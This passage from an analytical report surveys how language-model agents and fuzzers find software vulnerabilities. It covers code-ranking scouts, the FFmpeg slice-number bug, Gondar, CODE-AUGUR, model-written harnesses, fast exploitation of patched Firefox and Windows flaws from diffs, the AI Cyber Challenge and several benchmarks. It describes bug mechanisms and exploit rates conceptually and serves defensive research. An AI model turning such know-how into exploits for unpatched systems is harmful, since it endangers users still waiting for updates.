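They then tested the playbooks on 371 vulnerabilities from the first four months of 2026. GPT-5.4 found and demonstrated 4 of them (1.1%) with an empty playbook and 23 (6.2%) with the finished one. Playbooks also helped models that weren't used to develop them. The one developed with GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, raised the score of the smaller Qwen3.6-27B from 2.4% to 6.5%.

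The comparison for GPT-5.4 is good evidence that method matters, because nothing else changed. It is weaker evidence that choosing where to look matters, since the playbook also covers testing and reporting, and either could account for much of the gain. The score counts only the documented vulnerability in each case, so an agent that found a different real bug got no credit. Even with the playbook, GPT-5.4 failed to find and demonstrate about 94% of the documented vulnerabilities.

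The agents wrote every line of the playbook themselves, but they learned from vulnerabilities that people had already found and published. Their advice on where to look should therefore work best for bugs that resemble earlier ones. The same may be true of a model that ranks files, because it presumably learned to recognize dangerous code in large part from published accounts of past flaws.

### What the search leaves out

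All of these methods save money by leaving some code unread. Anthropic's ranking orders the files, so a team with more money can search further down the list, but OpenAI's scouts and OpenAnt's filter remove code from the search. In the Linux run, the scouts excluded more than 37 million lines.

The scouts were right to leave out any part of the kernel that an ordinary user can't reach, because a flaw there can't give that user control of the machine. The same flaw might still help a different attacker, such as someone who plugs in a malicious device, so the count of 948 applies to only one kind of attack. The scouts may also have been wrong about what a user can reach. In OpenBSD, the code that crashed the machine looked unreachable until the model took into account that the byte numbers wrap around.

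How much a poor ranking matters depends on what counts as success. In an open-ended search, a system that ranks a file badly may miss one bug among many, but the campaign can still find hundreds of zero-days. When the task is to find one known bug, ranking its file badly can make the whole attempt fail. A system could therefore do very well in a real campaign and poorly on a benchmark, even if it ranks files equally well in both.

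The number of bugs found doesn't reveal how good the ranking was either. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs, and agents read 7% of the code and find every bug in it:

| Share of all bugs in the code the agents read | Bugs found | Bugs missed | Bugs per line, compared with the unread code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 200 | 53 times as many |
| 60% | 600 | 400 | 20 times as many |
| 40% | 400 | 600 | 9 times as many |

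In all three cases the agents read the part of the program richest in bugs, and stopping there makes financial sense. But whoever runs the search sees only the bugs that were found, and can't tell from a total of 400 whether the program had 500 or 1,000.

A more direct test would have agents read a random sample of the rejected code as carefully as they read the code the scouts chose. Finding many bugs in the sample would show that the scouts had chosen badly. This test would be affordable for the Linux run, which cost about $240 per target, including all the later stages. At that rate, 500 randomly chosen pieces of similar size would cost at most about $120,000, and less if few of them needed follow-up.

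Finding no bugs at all would be only partly reassuring. The rejected code amounts to about 67,000 pieces of that size, and by a standard statistical rule, a clean sample of 500 is still compatible with bugs in up to 0.6% of them, or about 400 pieces. Even that estimate assumes that the agents would have noticed every bug in the pieces they read.

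## What does fuzzing add, and what does it miss?

Long before language models, researchers could search for bugs without knowing where to look, mainly by fuzzing. Without analysing the code, a fuzzer can try strange inputs that no person would think of, with little effort. But it struggles to find bugs that are triggered only by inputs with a precise structure, and it only detects failures that a machine can recognise.

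### How a fuzzer searches

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, meaning they record which parts of the program run on each input. To test the invented photo library, the fuzzer might start with a few ordinary photos. It picks one, changes some bytes at random and runs the library on the result. If the altered photo reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer saves it to alter again later. Otherwise it discards the photo and tries again.

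Suppose one random change sets a photo's version number to the old format's. Code for the old format runs for the first time, so the fuzzer saves the photo. A later change to the same photo raises the caption length from 10 to 5,000, and `read_caption` copies 4,990 bytes too many. If each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance per run, making them one after the other takes about 20,000 runs on average, provided the fuzzer keeps working on the saved photo, compared with about 100 million to make both at once.

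Copying too many bytes doesn't always crash a program, so testers usually add a sanitizer, most often AddressSanitizer. The fuzzer can then record the bug without any information about captions.

A library can't run by itself, so the fuzzer also needs a harness, a short program that passes the generated bytes to the library. According to *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a harness has to turn raw bytes into suitable arguments, call the library's functions in a sensible order, handle errors and release any memory it used. The harness also limits which code the fuzzer can reach. If a harness opens photos but never reads their captions, the fuzzer could run for years without reaching `read_caption`.

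Fuzzing is still a form of unguided discovery, because whoever writes the harness chooses an entry point to the program without knowing where its bugs are. It also works on a large scale. Sheng and colleagues note that Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,000 open-source projects. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that the service is free and has found tens of thousands of bugs since 2016.

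In directed fuzzing, someone chooses a target line of code, and the fuzzer favours inputs that bring the program closer to it. This suits a tester who already suspects a particular function, but it doesn't help a tester decide where to look.

### The FFmpeg bug

A fuzzer can run a faulty line of code without exposing the fault. This happened with a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a library that browsers, phones and streaming services use to process video. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found the bug in FFmpeg's code for H.264, a common video format.

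H.264 divides each frame into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and groups the blocks into slices. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes has to check whether the neighbouring block belongs to the same slice, using a table that holds a slice number for every position in the frame. Before decoding starts, FFmpeg fills the table with the number 65,535, which stands for "no slice here yet".

Real video uses only a few slices per frame, so normally no slice is numbered 65,535. But the slice counter has no upper limit, so an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. When FFmpeg processes a block from the last slice at the edge of the frame, the slice's number matches the table entry for a position outside the picture, so FFmpeg treats a block that doesn't exist as real. It then writes outside its memory and crashes.

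The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. According to Anthropic, automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the bug (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Coverage feedback is little help here, because a frame with 300 slices can run the same code as a frame with 3. The fuzzer would have to add tens of thousands of well-formed slices with almost no sign that it was getting closer to the bug. A model can identify from the source code that the counter could reach the reserved number, then build the frame to test it.

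Carlini and colleagues selected the bug partly because fuzzers had missed it, so it illustrates a weakness in fuzzing but doesn't show how common such bugs are. It also isn't a critical flaw. An attacker can write only a few bytes out of bounds, and the team thinks it would be hard to turn that into a working exploit. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost roughly $10,000, and found several other important vulnerabilities.

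### Fuzzing Java with more machines

If fuzzers miss bugs only because they haven't run long enough, more computing power should help. Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on 54 vulnerabilities in 22 Java projects in *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*. The researchers include members of Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for systems that find and repair bugs.

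Jazzer, a leading Java fuzzer, triggered 8 of 54 vulnerabilities when it ran on 3 processor cores for 12 hours per harness. A larger test, on 50 cores for 24 hours, used about 33 times as much computing (7.2 CPU-years in total) and also triggered 8. The larger test reached the vulnerable code in 21 other cases but never produced an input that set off the flaw, and in the remaining 25 it didn't reach the code. Half of the targets had reached 95% of their maximum coverage within 15 minutes.

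Adding machines sometimes makes no difference, as with one vulnerability planted for the contest. The program runs an attacker's command only if a web request contains a secret phrase. It checks the phrase with SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a fixed-length code and is practically impossible to reverse. Random changes would almost never produce the phrase, but anyone who reads the source code can see it. More machines increase n in the formula for repeated attempts, but that hardly matters when p is almost zero.

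The researchers then combined Jazzer with language-model agents in a system called Gondar. For each project, Gondar lists the calls to functions that can be dangerous, such as those that run commands or open files. With GPT-5, it cut 8,262 such calls across the benchmark to 383, while keeping 52 of the 54 vulnerable ones. One agent reads the code leading to each remaining call and writes inputs meant to reach it. Another tries to change the inputs that reach the call so that they trigger a flaw. Jazzer runs at the same time, altering the agents' inputs and passing what it finds back to them.

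| System | Starting information, besides the harness | Vulnerabilities triggered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer, 3 cores for 12 hours | None | 8 | $98 |
| Jazzer, 50 cores for 24 hours | None | 8 | $3,264 |
| Jazzer with directed fuzzing | Exact location | 12 | $98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro agent without a fuzzer | Exact location and type of flaw | 16 | $117 |
| Gondar with GLM-5, an open-weight model | Type of flaw | 35 | $392 |
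| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Type of flaw | 41 | $3,051 |

Knowing the exact location helped little. Directed fuzzing triggered only four more vulnerabilities than ordinary fuzzing, and an agent that knew the location and type of flaw still failed on 38 of the 54. For these bugs, building the right input was a large part of the difficulty. The agent's model usage cost only about $19, though, so an agent that tried for longer might have done better.

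Together, the agents and the fuzzer also found seven vulnerabilities that neither found alone. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes a flaw in the program ZooKeeper that only a specially built archive file could trigger. An agent produced archives that were nearly right, and random changes by the fuzzer, Jazzer, made one of them work.

Fuzzing probably does better elsewhere than it did in these tests. Of the 54 vulnerabilities, 20 came from the contest and the researchers planted another 15, so only 19 were documented flaws in real software. Most of the 54 were flaws in how Java programs use files, commands and structured data, and fuzzing has a much better record on memory errors in C and C++. Gondar's searches were also only partly unguided, because the researchers told it which type of flaw to look for.

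### Letting a fuzzer test a model's assumptions

An agent that tests every suspected bug can avoid false alarms, but it doesn't test functions it has wrongly judged safe. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that makes the model write down the assumptions behind its judgment that code is safe. The system adds each assumption to the program as an assertion, a line that checks a condition and raises an error if it is false. A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes the assertion fail.

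One example comes from Little CMS, a library that converts colours. The library keeps two records of how many values describe each pixel, and the two should match. The code checks this, but the check has an exception, so a malicious colour profile can set one record to 13 and the other to 1. The mismatch causes no problem until the program tries to read 13 values from four bytes of memory, an error that a sanitizer would detect.

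A model could easily miss the exception and treat the check as sound. A fuzzer could create the mismatch but wouldn't count it as progress, so it would probably move on before causing the crash. CODE-AUGUR can add an assertion that the two numbers are equal, which gives the fuzzer a much easier target. For some assertions, the fuzzer also gets a measure of how close each input comes to making them fail. When an assertion fails, the model checks whether it has found a bug or made a wrong assumption about harmless behaviour. If the assumption was wrong, the model corrects it and the fuzzer starts again.

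Luo and colleagues compared CODE-AUGUR with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and Atlantis, the system that won the AI Cyber Challenge. They used two sets of known vulnerabilities, one from the contest and one from projects with recently disclosed bugs. Each system had up to four hours and $100 per task, and all received a harness. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the systems found:

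| System | Known contest bugs | New bugs in contest projects | Known recent bugs | New bugs in recent projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-AUGUR | 33 of 39 | 26 | 8 of 24 | 50 |
| Claude Code | 32 of 39 | 12 | 10 of 24 | 26 |
| Atlantis | 25 of 39 | 11 | 9 of 22 | 20 |

CODE-AUGUR was no better than Claude Code at recovering known bugs overall, but it found far more new ones. Its lead was fairly broad on the contest projects, where it found new bugs in 11 of the 23 task groups, compared with 6 for Claude Code. On the recent projects, however, 37 of its 50 new bugs came from four versions of one program, gpsd, which processes satellite positioning data. Some of these may be the same bug in several versions. Without gpsd, CODE-AUGUR found 13 new bugs and Claude Code found 26, though nearly all of Claude Code's were in a single project.

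Across both sets, CODE-AUGUR found 117 bugs: 45 through broken assumptions, 54 by the model reading the code, and 18 through ordinary fuzzing. The assertions clearly helped, but some of those 45 bugs might have been found without them. CODE-AUGUR also cost an average of $45 per audit, against $16 for Claude Code, so part of its lead may come from doing more work.

Luo and colleagues also ran CODE-AUGUR on widely used software without giving it a harness. It found 22 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven projects, half of them in gpsd. Maintainers have confirmed or fixed 16. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, from Imperial College London, points out that the method still depends on the model writing useful assertions. If the model gets the purpose of a piece of code wrong, its assertion may repeat the error.

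### Harnesses written by models

Language models can also help fuzzers by writing harnesses, which lets fuzzing reach code that nobody had time to cover by hand. Google's OSS-Fuzz team began using models this way in 2023. Google (2024) reported that by November 2024, model-written harnesses had covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects and revealed 26 new vulnerabilities. One was in OpenSSL, which secures much internet traffic. It had probably existed for two decades, and Google says the existing harnesses couldn't have found it.

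Another of the bugs was in cJSON, a library for reading structured data, in a function that already had a human-written harness. Different settings and sequences of calls can run the same lines in different program states, so a second harness can be useful even when the first runs every line.

Newer systems produce harnesses much faster. According to FuzzingBrain's *Two-Week Numbers*, a team in 2026 generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries used by the Chromium browser and reported 30 vulnerabilities. Maintainers had confirmed or fixed 16 of these and rejected 3 as false positives, while 11 still awaited review. The team's own checks had already removed another 52 crashes. Since 2023, Google has also moved on to repairs. Kilian and Ingram announced in July 2026 that an AI agent called CodeMender would propose patches for memory errors that OSS-Fuzz finds in C and C++ projects. Google engineers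 would review each patch during the trial.

These harnesses vary widely in quality. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that between 94% and nearly 100% of the crashes from three earlier harness-writing tools were false positives, compared with 20% for its own system. In *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), generated harnesses exposed 15 real bugs but also caused 43 false crashes, often because they called functions in the wrong state or gave them impossible arguments.

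People make similar mistakes when they write harnesses. Sheng and colleagues checked 586 harnesses already in use by OSS-Fuzz and found 53 faults, of which maintainers confirmed 45. Some faults cause false crashes, while others hide real bugs. Repairing one harness exposed an error in OpenSSL that was more than 25 years old.

### What a sanitizer can confirm

Carlini and colleagues write that tools like AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations", and that they hadn't seen a false positive in FFmpeg. This is compatible with the high false-positive rates of generated harnesses, because a real memory error isn't necessarily a vulnerability in the library. If AddressSanitizer reports a read beyond the end of a buffer, that read almost certainly happened, but the report doesn't show whether the library or the harness was at fault.

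In the invented photo library, a harness could call `read_caption` directly with a length of 5,000 and cause a memory error. If every real route to that function first rejected such lengths, no photo could trigger the error, and an attacker couldn't use it. The old format skips the check, so the bug is real, but the sanitizer's report would look much the same in both cases. Anthropic's agents avoid much of this problem when they run the actual program, because the input then has to pass the program's normal checks.

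A sanitizer also doesn't measure severity. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-8E67XSC7 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describes an FFmpeg crash that three separate fuzzing runs reproduced. Claude and an outside security firm both rated it high, but the report had no root-cause analysis and no severity rating from the maintainer. The number of crashes can also far exceed the number of bugs. FuzzingBrain's *Three Gates Before We File* gives the example of an overnight run that produces 24,000 crashing inputs, most of them from the same few causes.

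The absence of a sanitizer error is even weaker evidence that code is safe. In gpsd, a data packet could report more visible satellites than the program had room for, which made several functions read or write out of bounds. Developers first limited the number in only one of those functions. The original test no longer triggered a sanitizer error, but the bad number was still in memory for the other functions to use. CODE-AUGUR's assertion that the number should never exceed 184 would still have failed. The assertion was later found to be too strict, because one real receiver could report 230 satellites, and the developers enlarged the program's storage.

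Memory sanitizers don't detect logic, authentication or cryptographic flaws unless these also cause a memory error. Two of the flaws CODE-AUGUR found are typical examples. In Chisel, a tool for tunnelling network traffic, a rule limiting which addresses a user could reach also allowed addresses that merely contained the permitted text. In Lightway, a VPN, the cryptographic check that detects tampering didn't cover part of each packet, so an outsider could alter that part and disrupt the connection.

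Some sanitizers can recognise flaws other than memory errors if a precise rule defines them. Jazzer's sanitizers, for example, can report when an attacker's input determines which command a program runs. No such general rule defines who should have access to a network address, because that depends on what the owner intended. Luo and colleagues therefore read the code behind each of their 22 reported vulnerabilities and judged whether it did what its developers wanted.

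## Does a code change give the location away?

A code change often gives the location away. A diff lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program, so it can narrow a search from millions of lines to a few hundred. A security fix usually changes the code around the flaw it removes. A new commit (a recorded change to a project's code) may have introduced a flaw. An old fix can also help someone find similar mistakes elsewhere that nobody has corrected.

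### What a security fix reveals

A security fix gives away a flaw's location and much of its mechanism, as in the photo library example, so a model that starts from the fix is doing guided analysis of an n-day. Xiao and colleagues timed how long models take to go from a fix to a proof of concept. For each of 18 Firefox fixes, they gave the model the diff, the component's name and Mozilla's severity rating, but removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview produced its fastest proof of concept in about 12 minutes. It had 13 within 40 minutes, and the fourteenth took about three hours. These are the best times from three attempts per flaw, but the model was also fairly consistent. Given 50 attempts at each flaw, it succeeded every time on 7 of the 18. Among Anthropic's other models, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a proof of concept for 2 of the flaws and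 Claude Opus 4.8 for 11.

Keeping the source code secret offers limited protection. Microsoft publishes its Windows fixes as compiled programs, so the researchers gave the models the compiled versions from before and after each fix, a list of the functions that differed, and Microsoft's short advisory. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the first in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours, for about $2,200. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those. The flaws dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the models are unlikely to have remembered them from training.

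Anthropic tested its own models on machines prepared for the purpose and told the models which changes were security fixes. Someone watching a public repository would first have to pick the fixes out from the ordinary changes. The study also didn't include runs without the diff, so it can't show how much the diff helped. In the EvoHunt tests, GPT-5.4 found and demonstrated only about 6% of documented vulnerabilities when it had to search whole projects, which suggests that the diff helps a lot, though those tests used a different model and different software.

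Models can help sort publicly known flaws by whether they can be exploited. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel. It chose 40 as potentially exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. The public record understated one of the flaws. A fuzzer had classified it as an invalid read because its sanitizer reported the first bad access, but the same bug also let an attacker change memory.

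This affects how long users can safely wait before updating. The time between a flaw's disclosure and widespread patching is called the patch gap. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that models could shrink it dramatically. Firefox users are at risk even before they have an update to install. Fixes for the flaws in the study appeared in Mozilla's public source code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them, and Mythos Preview had its first working exploit in just under an hour.

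For Windows, Xiao and colleagues used the schedule of Microsoft's Autopatch service as a benchmark. The service typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a fleet's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. Such delays were less risky when attackers needed weeks to exploit a patched flaw. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 n-days took attackers a month or more to exploit. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

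### Checking new code as it arrives

Defenders can use diffs to look for flaws before they reach users. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes an agent, renamed Codex Security in March 2026, that first reads a project's whole repository and writes a threat model. The threat model describes what the project needs to protect and how its design does so. The agent then checks each new commit against the repository and the threat model. If it finds a possible vulnerability, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated environment and drafts a fix for a person to review.

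The agent needs the rest of the repository because a diff may contain only part of a flaw. Suppose the photo library's developers had added support for the old format in a single commit. The diff would show a new call to `read_caption`, but the unchecked copy would be in a file that the commit didn't touch. The FFmpeg bug arose similarly, when a 2010 rewrite made a 2003 mistake dangerous.

OpenAI found in its testing that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs, or 120 in 10,000. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 108 of those 120, along with 988 harmless commits, so about 10% of its reports would be right. That is much better than the 0.9% in the earlier example of a whole program, but most reports would still be false alarms, which is why the step that tries to trigger each flaw matters. The share of correct reports would be even lower for security work, since many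 bugs aren't vulnerabilities.

When a team first connects a repository, the agent scans its history for existing problems. That history contains every change that built the program, so scanning it amounts to searching the whole codebase by commit instead of by file, whereas checking a new commit limits the search to what that commit changed. The agent also has to work out whether later changes have already removed each flaw.

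OpenAI reports that the agent identified 92% of the known and planted vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories. It gives no false-alarm rate, and the figure doesn't separate flaws found in individual commits from flaws found by searching a whole repository. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), about a programme to help open-source maintainers, gives a more concrete result. OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and developers fixed three of them within days of the flaws entering the code. OpenAI doesn't say whether the researchers were checking new commits or happened to search V8 soon after those flaws appeared.

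### Looking for relatives of an old bug

Programmers tend to repeat mistakes, and a fix may correct only the instance that somebody reported. In gpsd, for example, developers first limited the satellite count in one function and left other functions exposed. Variant analysis is the search for bugs similar to a known one. The known bug provides a mechanism to look for and sometimes a part of the program to start in.

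Big Sleep, a joint project of Google's Project Zero and Google DeepMind, provided an early example in 2024. The team collected recent commits to SQLite, a database engine built into most phones and browsers, and removed the trivial ones. It gave its agent the description and diff of each remaining commit and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. SQLite sometimes uses −1 as a special value in place of a column number. The agent found a function that didn't handle this value and could write to memory before the start of a list. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they received the report, before it reached an official release.

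Google had chosen variant analysis because starting from a known bug removes much of the ambiguity of an open-ended search. Big Sleep's next prominent find, announced in July 2025, also started from a clue. Google's threat analysts had found traces of attackers preparing to exploit an SQLite flaw but couldn't tell which one, and Big Sleep helped identify it as CVE-2025-6965. The following month, Google announced a first batch of 20 flaws in open-source software, including FFmpeg. It said the agent had found and reproduced each one without human help, although an expert reviewed the reports before they went out.

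In February 2026, Anthropic described a different use of past bugs. Claude Opus 4.6 had looked for vulnerabilities in Ghostscript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, but found nothing significant by fuzzing or reading the code. Without being given an old fix or any suggestion to look for one, it then searched the project's commit history and found a change that added a bounds check to font handling. The model inferred that the code had been vulnerable without the check, looked for other places that called the same function, and found one that lacked the check.

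The engineers in Patch the Planet, most of them from the security company Trail of Bits, built a pipeline for variant analysis. It extracts the pattern behind each old CVE and sends a separate agent to search the target code for it. Each candidate must pass two checks for false positives and others for duplicates before an engineer examines it. OpenAI writes that this uncovered "many additional issues", but gives no number. By June 2026, all the programme's methods together had identified hundreds of security issues across 19 projects. OpenAI acknowledges that its models produce many false positives, and engineers reviewed every issue before it reached a maintainer.

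### A contest with and without diffs

The August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, came close to a direct test of how much a diff helps. Seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. In 16 of the scored tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in the codebase. The other 32 came with a diff, and *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that the target flaw in those tasks had to appear only after the diff was applied.

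The organisers planted 63 flaws, 33 in the whole-codebase tasks and 30 in the diff tasks. *AIxCC curl details* (2025), a post by the maintainer of the data-transfer tool curl, describes how the organisers injected flaws into existing source code. Zhang, Park and colleagues' *SoK* (2026) is the most detailed analysis, and several of its authors competed in the final, including members of the winning team. It is a different paper from the *SoK* on single functions. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for security surveys.

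The diffs with planted flaws changed between 163 and 1,407 lines. One changed 354 lines of Wireshark, a network analyser with 4.9 million lines of code, which narrowed the search about 14,000-fold. Diffs don't always help this much. One without a planted flaw, for the networking library Mongoose, changed more than a million lines, although the library had only about 403,000 lines of code.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37%. DARPA originally said the final had 70 planted flaws, and Carney gave the same figure at the award ceremony (*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*).

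DARPA's total doesn't separate the two types of task, but details from Zhang and colleagues narrow the possibilities. Of the nine flaws that no team found, at least two were in diff tasks, both in curl, and at least four were in a whole-codebase task on the document library PDFBox. The other three could be of either type:

| Type of task | Planted flaws | Found by at least one team | Found that parallel fuzzing missed |
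|---|---|---|---|
| Whole codebase | 33 | 26 to 29 (79% to 88%) | 7 |
| Diff | 30 | 25 to 28 (83% to 93%) | 15 |

The overall success rates are surprisingly close, partly because ordinary fuzzing, which doesn't need a location, could find about half of the planted flaws. The organisers had made most of the flaws in two of the whole-codebase projects easy for fuzzers to find, so that those projects would test patching instead. Teams also had 12 hours for each whole-codebase task and only 6 for each diff task.

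The last column is probably better evidence of what a diff adds. Zhang and colleagues compared the teams' systems with several fuzzers running in parallel, and found that the systems triggered 22 flaws the fuzzers missed. They attribute most of this gain to language models. Fifteen of the 22 were in diff tasks, where the systems could read the changed code and build an input aimed at it. This fits the idea that models do much better with a location, but the organisers didn't set the same flaw both with and without a diff, so the flaws in the diff tasks may have suited language models better.

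The failures had little to do with location. In the two curl tasks, the systems had diffs of 940 and 1,252 lines, but triggering the flaws required exact cryptographic calculations that the models kept getting wrong. In PDFBox, one easily triggered flaw kept making the program hang, which prevented the systems from reaching other flaws behind it.

Even the whole-codebase tasks included some help. According to *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), by one of the finalist teams, the systems received fuzzing harnesses in both types of task, which showed them some of each program's entry points.

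The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 shortly after the final. Zhang and colleagues list 25, at least 13 of them from whole-codebase tasks. Many were crashes caused by exhausted memory, which are usually less serious than flaws that let an attacker take control.

DARPA puts the average cost at about $152 per task, but Carney defines that as the cost per success of any kind, including a patch or a correct judgement of somebody else's bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or roughly $6,650 for each planted flaw found, although several teams often paid to find the same flaw.

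### Which finds were unguided

The n-day results from Firefox and Windows are guided analysis because the fix had already identified the faulty code. The contest's diff tasks were also guided for the planted flaws, since the organisers knew where each flaw was and provided the few hundred lines that contained or exposed it.

Big Sleep was partly guided to its first SQLite find. The bug was a zero-day, but people had selected the commits and told the agent to look for related problems. Its July 2025 find was also partly guided, because it started from traces left by attackers. So were the variants from Patch the Planet, where the pipeline gave each agent a pattern to search for. These finds show that a model can recognise a familiar mistake in unfamiliar code, which is harder than judging a single function but easier than searching with no idea what to look for.

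Scanning new commits is also not strictly unguided discovery, because the model is given a small area to examine. It gets no hint that the area contains a flaw, since nobody has marked the commit as suspect and nearly 99% of commits are harmless. A tool could catch every new flaw on the day it was added and still be poor at finding flaws that have been in the program for twenty years, so results from scanning commits should be counted separately.

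The flaws found in the contest's whole-codebase tasks count as unguided discovery, though fuzzers could have found about three quarters of them. A flaw that Codex Security finds in its first scan of a repository also counts if nobody tells it where to look.

Opus 4.6's find in Ghostscript also counts as finding a vulnerability without being told where it was. The old fix was an excellent clue, but the model found it in the repository and recognised its importance by itself, just as a model that ranks files chooses its own starting points. The approach still depended on somebody having fixed the earlier bug, and it would have had no starting point in a project without such a fix in its history.

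## How well do models score when the location is withheld?

Models score much lower when they aren't told where a bug is, but the size of the drop depends on what counts as success. In one 2026 test, GPT-5.4 found and fixed a real bug in about two thirds of its tasks, but it found and fixed the bug the testers had on record in only 22%.

### What each benchmark gives away

PrimeVul reveals the most about where to look, because the model gets a single function and only has to label it vulnerable or safe. Its scores therefore measure guided analysis, as do Fort's tests of small models at AISLE. Priyanshu and colleagues count 6,968 vulnerable functions in PrimeVul, all from C and C++ programs.

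In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give an agent a whole program and a short description of a bug, and ask for an input that triggers the bug. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words and usually include the bug's type, cause and approximate location. One description names the faulty function, so the agent can find the code with a text search.

BountyBench has 40 bugs and four settings that reveal different amounts of information. CVE-Bench has 40 web applications with known flaws. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI runs 34 of them in a "0-day" setting, which gives the agent no description of the flaw. OpenAI also withholds the source code, so the test doesn't measure how well the agent can search a codebase. The agent has to probe a running application from outside, and it scores only if it builds a working exploit.

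Two newer benchmarks come closer to unguided discovery. Priyanshu and colleagues' Vulnerability Localization Benchmark (VLoc Bench) gives the agent only a weakness class as a hint. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent a codebase and the tools to build and run it, but doesn't name a weakness.

| Benchmark | Bugs | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
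| PrimeVul | 6,968 | One function | The right label |
| CyberGym, main setting | 1,507 | A whole program and a description of the bug | A crash caused by that bug |
| BountyBench | 40 | A whole program and one of four amounts of information | A working exploit |
| VLoc Bench | 500 | A whole program and a weakness class | Naming the files that the fix changed |
| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | A whole program that it can run | A crash and a working fix |
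| CVE-Bench, "0-day" setting | 34 | A running web application without its source code | A working exploit |

### With and without a description

Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at each of CyberGym's four levels of help. It reproduced 3.5% of the documented bugs when given only the code, and about 9.4% (141 of 1,507) when also given a description of the bug. The third level adds a record of where the program crashed and the fourth adds the fix, and both raised the score considerably. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes these last two levels as leaking parts of the solution.

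Adding a description of a couple of dozen words nearly tripled GPT-4.1's score. But of the 142 bugs that became public after the model's training data ended, it reproduced 5 without a description and 8 with one, a difference that could easily be chance.

Priyanshu and colleagues cite BountyBench and the two CyberGym benchmarks as evidence that performance changes sharply with how much information models are given. BountyBench is much smaller than the other two, so one bug changes its score by 2.5 percentage points.

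Newer models do far better with a description of the bug. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article about Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on CyberGym and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%. Both models had the description, so these scores measure how well a model can trigger a bug it has been told about.

CyberGym-E2E provides the best comparison for models from 2026. In one setting, the agent gets a crash log and an input that triggers the bug, and has to write a fix. In the other, it gets only the code and has to find a bug, trigger it and fix it. Each task had a limit of $10 and 90 minutes, but the researchers also ran Opus 4.6 with no cost limit.

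| Model | Fixed the bug when given the crash | Caused any crash without help | Found and fixed any bug | Found and fixed the documented bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 84.1% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 85.8% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

Only about a third of GPT-5.4's successful fixes dealt with the documented bug. The researchers judged this by testing whether each fix also stopped the original crash. Some of the others may have fixed a related fault in the same code, and many probably fixed unrelated bugs.

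Budget affects scores almost as much as the choice of model. Removing the cost limit raised Opus 4.6's score on documented bugs from 15.7% to 26.2%. The older Opus 4.5 found and fixed a bug of any kind in 0.4% of tasks with a $1 limit, 11.0% with a $5 limit, 19.2% with a $10 limit and 34.1% with no limit.

The paper describes a typical successful run as starting with the agent reading a description of the vulnerability, which this setting is supposed to withhold. If some agents did get a description, these scores are too high as a measure of unguided discovery.

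### VLoc Bench

VLoc Bench, published in September 2026, measures only whether a model can find the right files. Its 500 vulnerabilities come from public security advisories for 290 projects, almost all in the package collections for Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. The vulnerabilities cover 147 weakness classes, the most common being resource exhaustion, in which an attacker makes a program use up its memory or processing time.

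The model gets only the weakness class and 15 read-only commands, then names the files it considers vulnerable or reports that it found nothing. The right answers are the program files the developers changed in their fix, excluding tests and documentation. The median fix changed three such files.

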